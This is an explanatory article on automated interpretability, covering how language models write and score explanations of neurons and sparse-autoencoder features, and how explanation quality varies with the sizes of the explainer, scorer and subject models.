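# How the quality of automated explanations changes with the size of the explaining model and of the model explained

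## What is an automated explanation, and how is its quality scored?

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in plain language, what happens inside other language models. A language model computes a very large number of internal values as it processes text, and training determines what those values respond to, rather than a human designer. To find out what one internal unit does, a researcher can collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. This is slow even for one unit, and a fairly small model has hundreds of thousands. Researchers therefore now use a language model to write a short description of each unit, then use a language model again to test how well the description predicts the unit's activity.

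The method took its present form in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). That paper used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure involves a subject model, whose internals need explaining, an explainer model, which writes the explanation, and a scorer model, which predicts the subject's activity from the explanation. Most authors call the scorer a simulator when it predicts the strength of that activity token by token. In the original work, GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

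When OpenAI announced the work, it expected explanations to improve as models became more capable, and hoped eventually to interpret its largest models to find safety problems before and after deployment. That plan requires explanations to remain good as the explainer gets stronger and the subject gets larger at the same time. The evidence on whether they do consists mostly of scores, so interpreting it requires knowing how a score is calculated.

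### From a neuron to an explanation

A neuron is a single unit in a layer of the subject model. It produces one number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. For most neurons on most tokens, that number is at or near zero. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bills and colleagues generated explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest single activations. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the pattern.

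Later pipelines show the explainer ordinary text with the active tokens marked. In a 2024 example from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and a reader soon sees that the unit is active on idioms. Lee and colleagues found that a plain format of this kind needs 886 tokens per neuron, compared with 2,338 for the original list of pairs.

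The explainer works only from texts with some words highlighted, the same material a person would have. It has no access to the subject's weights or to the calculation behind an activation. Its explanation summarizes when a unit is active. OpenAI acknowledged that this leaves out the mechanism that produces the activation and the activation's effect on the model's later output.

Next, the simulator receives the explanation and some new excerpts without their activations. To predict each token's activation, it assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the released code takes the weighted average. If the simulator puts 70% on 9 and 30% on 8, the predicted activation is 8.7. The last step compares these predictions with the neuron's actual activations.

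### The simulation score

The comparison is a Pearson correlation, the ordinary statistical measure of how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the definition that OpenAI's code uses, which pools all tokens of all test excerpts into one long list. With a for the true activation of a token, p for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the score is

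r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

For example, suppose a neuron is active mainly on the names of months, and the test text has only five tokens.

| | On | 12 | March | they | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Prediction from "names of months" | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "dates" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 2, so their differences from the average are −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0, and their squares add up to 48. The predictions from "names of months" also average 2. Their differences are −2, −1, 7, −2 and −2, and the squares add up to 62. Multiplying the two sets of differences token by token gives 4, 2, 42, 4 and 0, which add up to 52. The score is 52 divided by the square root of 48 × 62, or about 0.95.

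The predictions from "dates" average 3. Their distances from that average are 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, and the squares of those distances add up to 30. The products are now −4, −4, 12, 6 and 0, which total 10. The score is 10 divided by the square root of 48 × 30, or about 0.26. The explanation "dates" isn't false, since March is part of a date, but it scores lower because it leads the simulator to predict activation on "On" and "12" as well.

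Neither explanation accounts for the weak activation on "left". Predicting the 2 at the end as well would have raised the better score only from 0.95 to 0.99, because strong activations dominate a correlation. Chen notes that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the score. A simulator therefore has to get the pattern of activations right, but not their absolute size.

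A perfect score is 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the true activations score 0. The score can be negative if an explanation leads the simulator to predict high activations on the wrong tokens.

### Which texts go into the test

The score depends on the test excerpts as well as on the explanation. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activity worth predicting. Scoring therefore usually combines excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones, a method called top-and-random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the set behind each published GPT-2 XL score as ten texts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random. The top five supply strong activity to predict, and the random five penalise an explanation so loose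 that the simulator predicts activity everywhere. The set includes few weak or middling activations, and five random texts will seldom contain the near misses that would expose a slightly overbroad explanation.

A similar choice arises earlier, over which texts to show the explainer. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found that examples from across the whole range of activation strengths led to slightly better explanations on average than the top examples alone, though results for single units were mixed. One unit was active on "buffer" and related words. From the top examples, the explainer wrote about things that separate or protect. From the wider sample, it wrote a broader description that also included "buff" and "Buffy", and this did much better on tests covering the whole range (0.93 against 0.74 on one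 of the paper's accuracy scores). For another unit, the top examples were plainly about food, often leftovers, but the wider sample led the explainer to a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored little better than chance.

### Why most neurons score badly, and what features are

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. By GPT-4's scoring, an explanation at that level covers most of the neuron's strongest activity. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or roughly one neuron in 180. The large majority of explanations scored poorly.

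Low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Even the best explainer could not write a short sentence that predicts this neuron's activity well.

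The leading account of why this happens is superposition. The model seems to have use for many more distinct items than a layer has neurons, so it represents each item by a pattern across many neurons and lets the patterns overlap. This works as long as few items are present at once. If this account is right, explanations should describe these patterns rather than individual neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering the patterns. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it is a small network with a single hidden layer. Call the subject's list of activations at one token x. The autoencoder computes

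c = ReLU(Mx + b) and then x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one pattern, and together the rows form a dictionary that is normally larger than x itself. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list c therefore gives the amount of each pattern present at this token, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x by adding the patterns up in those amounts. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the error of the rebuilding and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the amounts in use. A larger α pushes the autoencoder to manage with fewer patterns at once. Each dictionary item is a feature, and its entry in c is its activation, one number per token. From the explainer's point of view a feature therefore looks just like a neuron, and the same pipeline applies unchanged.

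*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did this for a one-layer model and, according to Anthropic's summary, decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Features are usually easier to describe than neurons, but some are still hard. Among the descriptions of the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

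### Detection and fuzzing

Dictionaries have since grown to hundreds of thousands of features or more, and simulation is expensive at that scale. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as scorer, would cost about $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation and $600 to $700 with their own alternatives. They also argue that because a typical feature is inactive on nearly every token, most of what there is to predict is whether it is active at all, so an explanation can serve as a classifier that separates active texts from inactive ones.

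Detection is the simpler of their two main tests. The scorer reads the explanation and a few short texts, then predicts, yes or no, whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. Their main comparisons used 200 texts per feature: 100 that activate it, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 that do not. Weak activations therefore count as much as strong ones, unlike in a top-and-random simulation.

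In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. EleutherAI's first version used only texts on which the feature was active. It marked the tokens where the feature was active in five out of every seven texts, and on average the same number of tokens in the wrong places in the other two. A scorer that identifies only the general topic of a text will fail this test.

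Both tests are scored by accuracy. When active and inactive items differ in number, researchers generally use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active items answered "yes" and the share of inactive items answered "no". On a set of 50 active and 20 inactive texts, a scorer that answered "yes" to everything would have an accuracy of 0.71 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing. To check this baseline, Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer explanations that belonged to other features, and the median was 0.51 on both tests. For real explanations of features in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, the median was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Explanations of the same model's neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59, even when the researchers kept only the 32 most active neurons at each token.

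An example from EleutherAI shows what an accuracy score can miss. Suppose a feature is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it fits every active text but also many inactive ones. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out the active texts where "stop" follows "won't". In principle, either fault can lower a detection score, but the broad explanation loses points only if the inactive texts include the word "stop", and random texts mostly do not.

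The same explanation can score well on one test and badly on another because the tests measure different things. Paulo and colleagues report that an explanation about verbs "that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match marked words such as "is" or "is needed" to the explanation, but it could not tell which unmarked sentences activated the feature, because nearly all of them contained a verb of that sort. Another explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because recognising a marked address is easy but identifying which parts of it are active is hard. Fuzzing and simulation both depend on identifying the right token, while detection depends on identifying the right kind of passage. Over 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with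 fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores.

### Scores that measure effects

The scores described so far test whether an explanation predicts activity from the text. Other scores measure how that activity affects the subject model's output.

Bills and colleagues regarded one of these, the ablation score, as the standard against which to check the correlation. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, let the subject model carry on, and measured how far its next-token predictions moved. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the formula. In words, it is

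1 − (shift in output with simulated activations) / (shift in output with the neuron fixed at its average)

The shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over token positions. Simulated activations score 1 if they leave the output unchanged and 0 if they change it as much as fixing the neuron at its average would. An error on a token where the neuron doesn't affect the output does not lower this score, although it would lower a correlation. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

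Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, starts from a class of features that input-based tests treat unfairly. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words to do with reputation when it is active. The texts that activate it have no simple common property, except that such a word is likely to come next, and its detection score was 0.6. To score features like this one, the researchers turn the feature up while the subject model writes a few tokens, and have it write without the change for comparison. They then measure how much more probable the explanation looks to the scorer after reading the altered text:

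S = average log p(explanation | altered text) − average log p(explanation | ordinary text)

Intervention scores can be compared fairly only when the interventions are equally strong, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until it changed the model's output distribution by a set amount. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that seem impossible to explain from their inputs can be explained well from their effects.

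Huang and colleagues devised a stricter causal test. They give the subject model a prompt it completes correctly, such as "The year after Y is", and replace the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with the activation it had for a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no such effect, even for highly rated explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. This is a reason not to treat a high correlation as evidence of causation.

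### Do the scores agree with people?

A score is of little use if it rises while human readers see no improvement. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well explanations fit texts on a four-point scale, from unrelated to matching the active tokens. The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 texts, with at least five texts per explanation. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores from the same work that take less compute had much lower correlations. The correlation was 0.34 for a score based on how much an explanation helps a model predict the text, and 0.32 for one based on the similarity between numerical representations of the explanation and the text.

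Correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 are fairly good for averages over many explanations but rather weak for judging any single one. With only 81 explanations, the order of the three best scores is also unreliable.

More recent checks, on even smaller samples, support the same conclusion. In *C2R* (2026), three people predicted the activity of 30 features using the same procedure as the scorer, GPT-5-mini, and 97.3% of the model's predictions matched theirs. The scores computed from the human and model predictions correlated at 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features without seeing the automated scores. The automated verdict on whether an explanation passed matched one researcher's on 38 features and the other's on 37. The two researchers agreed with each other on 37, so an automated score could not have done noticeably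 better. That score also took account of a feature's effects on output, so the result does not directly apply to fuzzing or simulation.

### Three sizes that can change

A reported score depends on the explainer, the scorer and the subject, and any of the three can be larger or smaller. Changing only the explainer gives the cleanest comparison, because the units, the test texts and the scorer stay the same. A higher score then has to come from the wording of the explanations.

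The same explanations can get different scores from different scorers. When Paulo and colleagues gave one set of explanations to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then to the 70-billion-parameter version, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.70 to 0.76. This makes it risky to compare scores across papers. Simulation needs the probabilities behind a model's answers, which OpenAI did not supply for GPT-4 through its public service, so Lee and colleagues, like *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), used versions of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Their scores are not on the same scale as those of Bills and colleagues. If an experimenter uses one model to both write and score explanations, switching to a bigger model changes the size of both the explainer and the scorer. Some recent work uses different models for the two jobs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026),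 a Qwen model and a Mistral model of similar size each write explanations, and each scores only the other's.

Changing the subject model alters more of the test than changing the explainer or simulator. A larger subject has different neurons, which are active on different texts, and it needs a new sparse autoencoder if the units being explained are features. A lower score may then mean that the larger model's internals are harder to put into words, or only that the new units are a worse sample of them. Bills and colleagues tested the effect of each model's size in separate experiments. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, scores rose slowly with a larger explainer, simulation improved with a larger simulator, and scores fell steeply as the subject grew.

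## Do stronger explainer models write better explanations?

Stronger explainers write better explanations when nothing else changes, but the measured gains are small. In the most detailed comparison, the gains almost vanish above a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, at least on two of the four scores. A human writer still beat every model on the simulation score. On other tests, explanations from 2025 models do much better than those from a small 2024 model. The explainers in all these experiments are ordinary language models that read a prompt with example texts and write an answer, with no special training for the job and no way to run tests of their own.

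### The first result

Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than human contractors, despite the slow rise in scores that Atkinson and Feucht describe. OpenAI took the gap as a sign of room for improvement.

An explainer could raise its score with wording that helps another model predict activations but makes no sense to a person. Bills and colleagues therefore checked whether people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, and found that they did.

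### Four explainers on the same features

Paulo and colleagues report scores for explanations written by three models and a human. The explained features come from a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. In their standard setup, the explainer reads 40 texts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each text. Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer in their other tests, and the matching figures suggest it was the scorer here too. The human explained only 100 features, and the simulation scores also cover 100.

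| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (explanation of another feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

All the figures are medians. A separate small model computes the embedding score, which is the probability that a text that activates the feature is closer to the explanation than a text that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

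Going from the 8B to the 70B explainer raised fuzzing scores by 0.06 and detection scores by 0.04. On fuzzing, the 8B model's explanations scored 0.19 higher than mismatched ones, about three quarters of the 70B model's margin of 0.25. Scores differed much more between features than between the two explainers. With the 70B explainer, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.67 to 0.86.

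The 8B row needs some caution because its fuzzing and detection results have exactly the same medians and quartiles as those from the separate test of the 8B model as scorer. This could be a coincidence, but one run may have supplied both sets of results, or the 8B model may have both written and scored the explanations. In either of those cases, the 0.06 would not measure the explainer's effect alone. The embedding score doesn't have this problem, because neither Llama model computes it, and it also rose, by 0.03.

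In an earlier test by the same group, better models also wrote better explanations. In July 2024, EleutherAI had several models explain 350 features of GPT-2, while one of the researchers explained 35. Open models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the later paper Llama 3.1 70B did as well as Claude on fuzzing and detection. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the later paper also used a different subject model, and the earlier work mostly used Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1.

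### Has the benefit levelled off?

Paulo and colleagues say that a larger explainer gives better explanations, but that their results suggest the benefit "tends to saturate". If so, researchers could save money without losing much quality. They estimate that explaining a million features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200, while EleutherAI had put the cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3,400.

The fuzzing and detection scores fit the claim, since Llama 70B, Claude and the human are all within 0.01 of one another. But three models are little evidence for it. Only the two Llama models have a published size, so the one known increase in size is from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The evidence for a plateau is a single comparison between two models from 2024, which cannot show how well a much stronger explainer would do.

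The other two scores fit the claim less well. The embedding score rises by 0.03 from the 8B to the 70B model and by another 0.03 from the 70B model to Claude, but this is weak evidence because embedding scores agreed poorly with people's ratings of explanations. The simulation scores are a bigger problem for the claim. They are also nearly flat from Llama 70B to Claude, but the human scores 0.06 higher than Claude, a larger gap than the one between the 8B model and Claude. Bills and colleagues, who also used simulation, found humans ahead of their best model too. Only the fuzzing and detection scores support the statement in Paulo and colleagues' main text that the models' explanations are similar to a human's.

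A better explanation could plausibly score higher on simulation but not on fuzzing, because a rough idea of the feature is usually enough to reject tokens marked at random. For the feature active on web addresses, specifying which part of the address matters could raise the simulation score a lot, but the fuzzing score by at most 0.03.

With 100 features, the human's 0.06 lead in median score could be partly luck. The paper gives a range beside each median, 0.32 to 0.39 for the human and 0.28 to 0.32 for Claude, and labels these ranges as the middle half of the features. They look too narrow for that, given that single features in the same paper have simulation scores from 0.04 to 0.73. They may instead be the uncertainty of the median, in which case the lead is probably real. Paulo and colleagues also do not describe how the human worked, which is a more serious gap. If the human looked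 at more texts than the models did, they had better evidence, and we could infer little about skill from the lead.

### Newer explainers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use more recent explainers, but none appears to compare a range of frontier models using the same examples, prompt and scorer. *SAGE* (2025) uses GPT-5 to write explanations for both its own method and its baseline, so it compares methods, not explainer models. The two explainers in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* have 32 and 24 billion parameters, which are too close to show an effect of size.

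The closest thing to a test of recent frontier models is a by-product of *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an explainer and compared its explanations with existing ones from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the site's default explanations, and the researchers also obtained versions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The comparison covers 300 features in each of six layers, two from each of three subject models.

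Their main measure, generative accuracy, reverses the usual test. A language model reads the explanation and writes ten sentences that should activate the feature. The score is the percentage of sentences that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. An explanation that is too broad scores poorly because most of the sentences written from it will leave the feature inactive.

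Two other measures are easier to pass. An explanation passes the input test if five sentences written to fit it activate the feature more, on average, than five unrelated ones. For the output test, the researchers turn the feature up while the subject model writes, and do the same with two random features. A judge model then has to pick out the right one of the three sets of text from the explanation, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Averaging the six layers gives these percentages:

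| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |

Explanations from GPT-5 and Claude score 13 to 16 points higher than the default ones on generative accuracy, and 11 to 13 points higher on the input test. They also helped people more. He et al. gave three annotators an explanation and two texts with similar content, and asked which text activated the feature. Out of 50 features, the annotators were right on average 31 times with the default explanations, 37 times with GPT-5's and 41 times with Claude's, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

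These differences are much larger than any in the Llama comparison, but they don't isolate the explainer's effect, because He and colleagues do not report whether the three models had the same prompt and example texts. The default explanations may also have been produced differently for different subjects. On Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the newer models gained 18 to 22 points of generative accuracy in every layer, while on Gemma 2 27B the changes ranged from a 2-point loss to a 7-point gain. The explainer that He and colleagues trained on the default explanations begins its descriptions with "The neuron fires on" for Gemma 2 27B, but not for the other two subjects. It presumably learned the phrase from the defaults, so the defaults for Gemma 2 27B may have come from a different prompt, or even a different model.

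I would expect a good part of the improvement to survive a controlled test, if only because the human annotators saw it as well.

 Better wording alone could hardly explain why people picked the right text 10 more times in 50.

### Why scores might stop rising

If fuzzing and detection scores really do level off at a 70B explainer, one possible cause is that the inactive texts in these tests are random, so an explanation gains little in score by being more precise. A stronger explainer does seem to be more precise. He et al. took 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at the pairs that were least alike inside the model. With the default explanations, 15.9% of these pairs had descriptions that ranked among the most similar tenth of all pairs, compared with 6.7% with explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

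Scores on this test can exceed 0.76, though. With the same explainer and scorer, Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.81 and a detection score of 0.83 for features of Llama 3.1 8B. Scores can be higher when the features are easier, but it is unclear whether a better explanation of a hard feature would also raise them.

Another possible cause is the evidence. An explainer can only describe a pattern that its examples reveal, and if 40 texts fit two different descriptions equally well, a stronger model has no good way to choose between them. Other results from Paulo and colleagues show how much the explainer's size matters next to the examples and the units:

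| Change | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer of 70B parameters instead of 8B | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| 40 examples instead of 10 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| Examples from the whole range of activation strengths instead of the top | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Dictionary of 131,000 features instead of 16,000 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Features instead of neurons | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.59 to 0.74 |

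Making the explainer almost nine times larger raised the fuzzing score by 0.06. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the fuzzing score by 0.03 and the detection score by nearly as much as the larger model did. With 60 examples, both scores were 0.01 lower than with 40. Paulo and colleagues say the lack of improvement beyond 40 may be specific to the explainer they used. They compared explainers at a single number of examples and varied that number for only one explainer, so a stronger model might still benefit from more examples.

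The choice of examples also affects the scores of individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) switched the explainer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini while keeping the scorer the same. They measured how well features kept their scores, using a coefficient that is 1 if scores differ only between features and near 0 if a feature's score is no more stable than chance. For detection, the coefficient was 0.75 on one subject model and 0.85 on the other when the explainer changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they instead drew a new random set of activating examples. Both explainers are fairly cheap models, so switching between them is a mild test, and some of the instability may come from the test texts rather than the explanations. Even so, the results give a reason to doubt any small difference between explainers that rests on a single draw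 of examples.

Some features are easier to explain from their effect on the model's output than from the texts that activate them. EleutherAI describes a feature in a small model called Pythia that was active on a mixture of function words and punctuation, in which Llama could find no pattern. When the researchers also listed the words that the feature makes Pythia more likely to produce, such as "her", "she" and "herself", Llama corrected its explanation to mention female pronouns. A stronger explainer might have inferred this from the texts alone by predicting what was likely to come next in each, but Paulo and colleagues point out that this means approximating the subject's own computation, which gets harder as the subject becomes more capable. Consistent with this, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 3 points higher than GPT-4o mini on the output test, a far smaller gain than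 on the tests about inputs.

EleutherAI found that extra information of this sort generally made no significant difference to scores, and that the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vague explanations. The researchers suspected that the model's size might be the cause. The 32-token texts may also hide an advantage of stronger explainers. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to miss features that depend on longer passages, and say that using longer examples would mean either showing fewer of them or using a much more powerful explainer.

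Some units may also have no good short description for any explainer to find. OpenAI raised this possibility in 2023, both for polysemantic neurons and for neurons that represent a single concept people have no word for. The best evidence is how much scores improve when the unit changes and the explainer doesn't. Features scored 0.14 higher than neurons on fuzzing, more than twice the gain from the larger explainer. Bills and colleagues found a bigger increase in one layer, where GPT-4's explanations of neurons had an average simulation score of 0.147. They searched for combinations of neurons that would be easy to explain, and reached an average of 0.718. They adjusted each combination to fit the predictions made from its explanation, so part of the increase comes from fitting the unit to the explanation. The result still shows that GPT-4 could write high-scoring explanations when the unit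 was easy to explain.

However, some explanations fail because the explainer, even a frontier model, misses a short and accurate description of the unit. He et al. describe a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-5 explained as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence written to fit this description did not activate the feature at all. The explainer they had trained instead described film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence written from that description activated the feature about four times as strongly as the highest value on record.

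The last possible cause is the prompt. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might have done better than Llama 70B if they had optimised the prompt for Claude. They also limit what any explainer can show, because they ask for a short description, tell the model not to list several possible interpretations, and discourage it from giving examples of the important tokens. An explainer that found two separate patterns in the texts, or the exact words that mattered, would have to leave some of that out. A simulator could have used those details to predict individual tokens, so the instructions may hold back a strong explainer more than a weak one, which would find fewer such details.

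## Can training or experiments make up for a weaker explainer?

A researcher without access to a stronger explainer can train a weak one, have it revise its explanations, or give it tools for experimenting on the subject model. Training helps, at least on the simulation score, where a small fine-tuned model with 25 attempts per neuron beat a human expert with about three. The evidence for revision and experiments is weaker. In one test, the same model explained features no better with experiments than without them. All of these methods require choosing the best of several explanations, so the result also depends on the scorer.

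### Training on the best of many attempts

An explainer run twice on the same neuron will often write two different explanations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an interpretability lab, used this variation to find better explanations. They collected many explanations of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron, four out of five explanations scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including one about "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

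Scoring so many explanations with a large prompted simulator would have cost too much, so the researchers fine-tuned a small one from Llama 3.1 8B. It reads an explanation and a text, and predicts each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training data was easy to get because running the subject model gives the true activations. They trained the first version on randomly chosen explanations, used it to find the best explanations for a new set of neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

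They trained the explainer in a similar way. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, the simulator picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write the winning explanation directly. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the tuned model's best explanations for 8,000 neurons.

The score of the best explanation rises quickly over the first few attempts, then more slowly. A power law fitted to the scores for up to 25 attempts correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. Choi and colleagues estimate that the original GPT-4o mini would need 150 attempts to match what the tuned version reaches in 50. The tuned Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better still, overtaking the model it had learned from. However, GPT-4o mini was the only prompted explainer in the comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a tuned 8B model would match a prompted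 frontier model.

The researchers compared the tuned GPT-4o mini with a human on 100 neurons. Four experts wrote trial explanations, and the highest scorer, one of the paper's authors, wrote the full set. This person saw the same examples as the model and could check drafts against the simulator. The researchers chose each side's best explanation on one set of texts and scored it on another.

| Simulator | Tuned explainer | Human | Neurons on which the explainer won |
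|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Humans had beaten the best model in both earlier studies that used simulation. At least part of the reversal probably comes from the number of attempts, since the explainer had 25 per neuron and the human averaged three. The human might well still write the better explanation if each had only one try.

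The fine-tuned simulator may also have favoured the explainer, because it had learned from explanations in much the same style. With the 70B simulator, which had no such training, the explainer's lead over the human fell from 0.06 to 0.04. Switching simulators also lowered the explainer's score by 0.23, almost four times its original lead.

Selection reduces the need for a strong explainer, but it does not save computing. Choi and colleagues spent about 4.6 cents per neuron, including 3.5 cents for writing explanations. That is over 170 times what Paulo and colleagues estimated for a single explanation from Llama 3.1 70B, mainly because each neuron needed 50 explanations, 25 for its strongest positive activations and 25 for its strongest negative ones.

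Variety among the attempts seems to matter. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores, and so did adding more worked examples to the prompt. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the explanations more alike. That can't fully explain the effect of the worked examples, which lowered the score even when the explainer had only one attempt.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to explain its own internals. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained this way explained their own internals better than other, more capable models did.

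### Revising an explanation with counterexamples

Revision can give the explainer new information about the neuron, which sampling more explanations cannot. Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad, so they asked it to suggest counterexamples to its own explanation, ran these through the subject model, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation using the resulting activations. For the feature active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a sentence about a bus stop would show the explainer that "the word 'stop'" is too broad.

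OpenAI listed revision among the changes that raised scores, but its announcement gives no figure for the gain. It also doesn't compare GPT-4's revisions with those of a weaker model, so it is unclear whether revision helps weak explainers catch up. It might not, because the explainer has to produce text that would disprove its own explanation, and a model that has misidentified the pattern may fail to do so.

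Counterexamples can also be found without relying on the explainer to imagine them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find close negatives, sentences that don't activate the feature but resemble ones that do. Close negatives also make scoring stricter than random inactive texts do. The researchers also had an explainer refine its explanations over several rounds, following a tree of alternatives, and report that this improved the explanations.

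### Giving the explainer tools for experiments

MAIA, short for *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), lets a model design a series of experiments to explain units in image models. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the explainer is GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. It receives a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and tools for finding the images that activate the neuron most, generating new images, editing existing ones, and recording the results for use in its next experiment. If the top images all showed dogs on grass, for instance, it could remove the grass and see whether the neuron stayed active.

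Part of MAIA's evaluation used artificial neurons with known labels. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, a 2022 method that describes a unit in a single step, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people who had the same tools. But MILAN doesn't use GPT-4V, so MAIA's advantage over it may come from the stronger model, the experiments or both.

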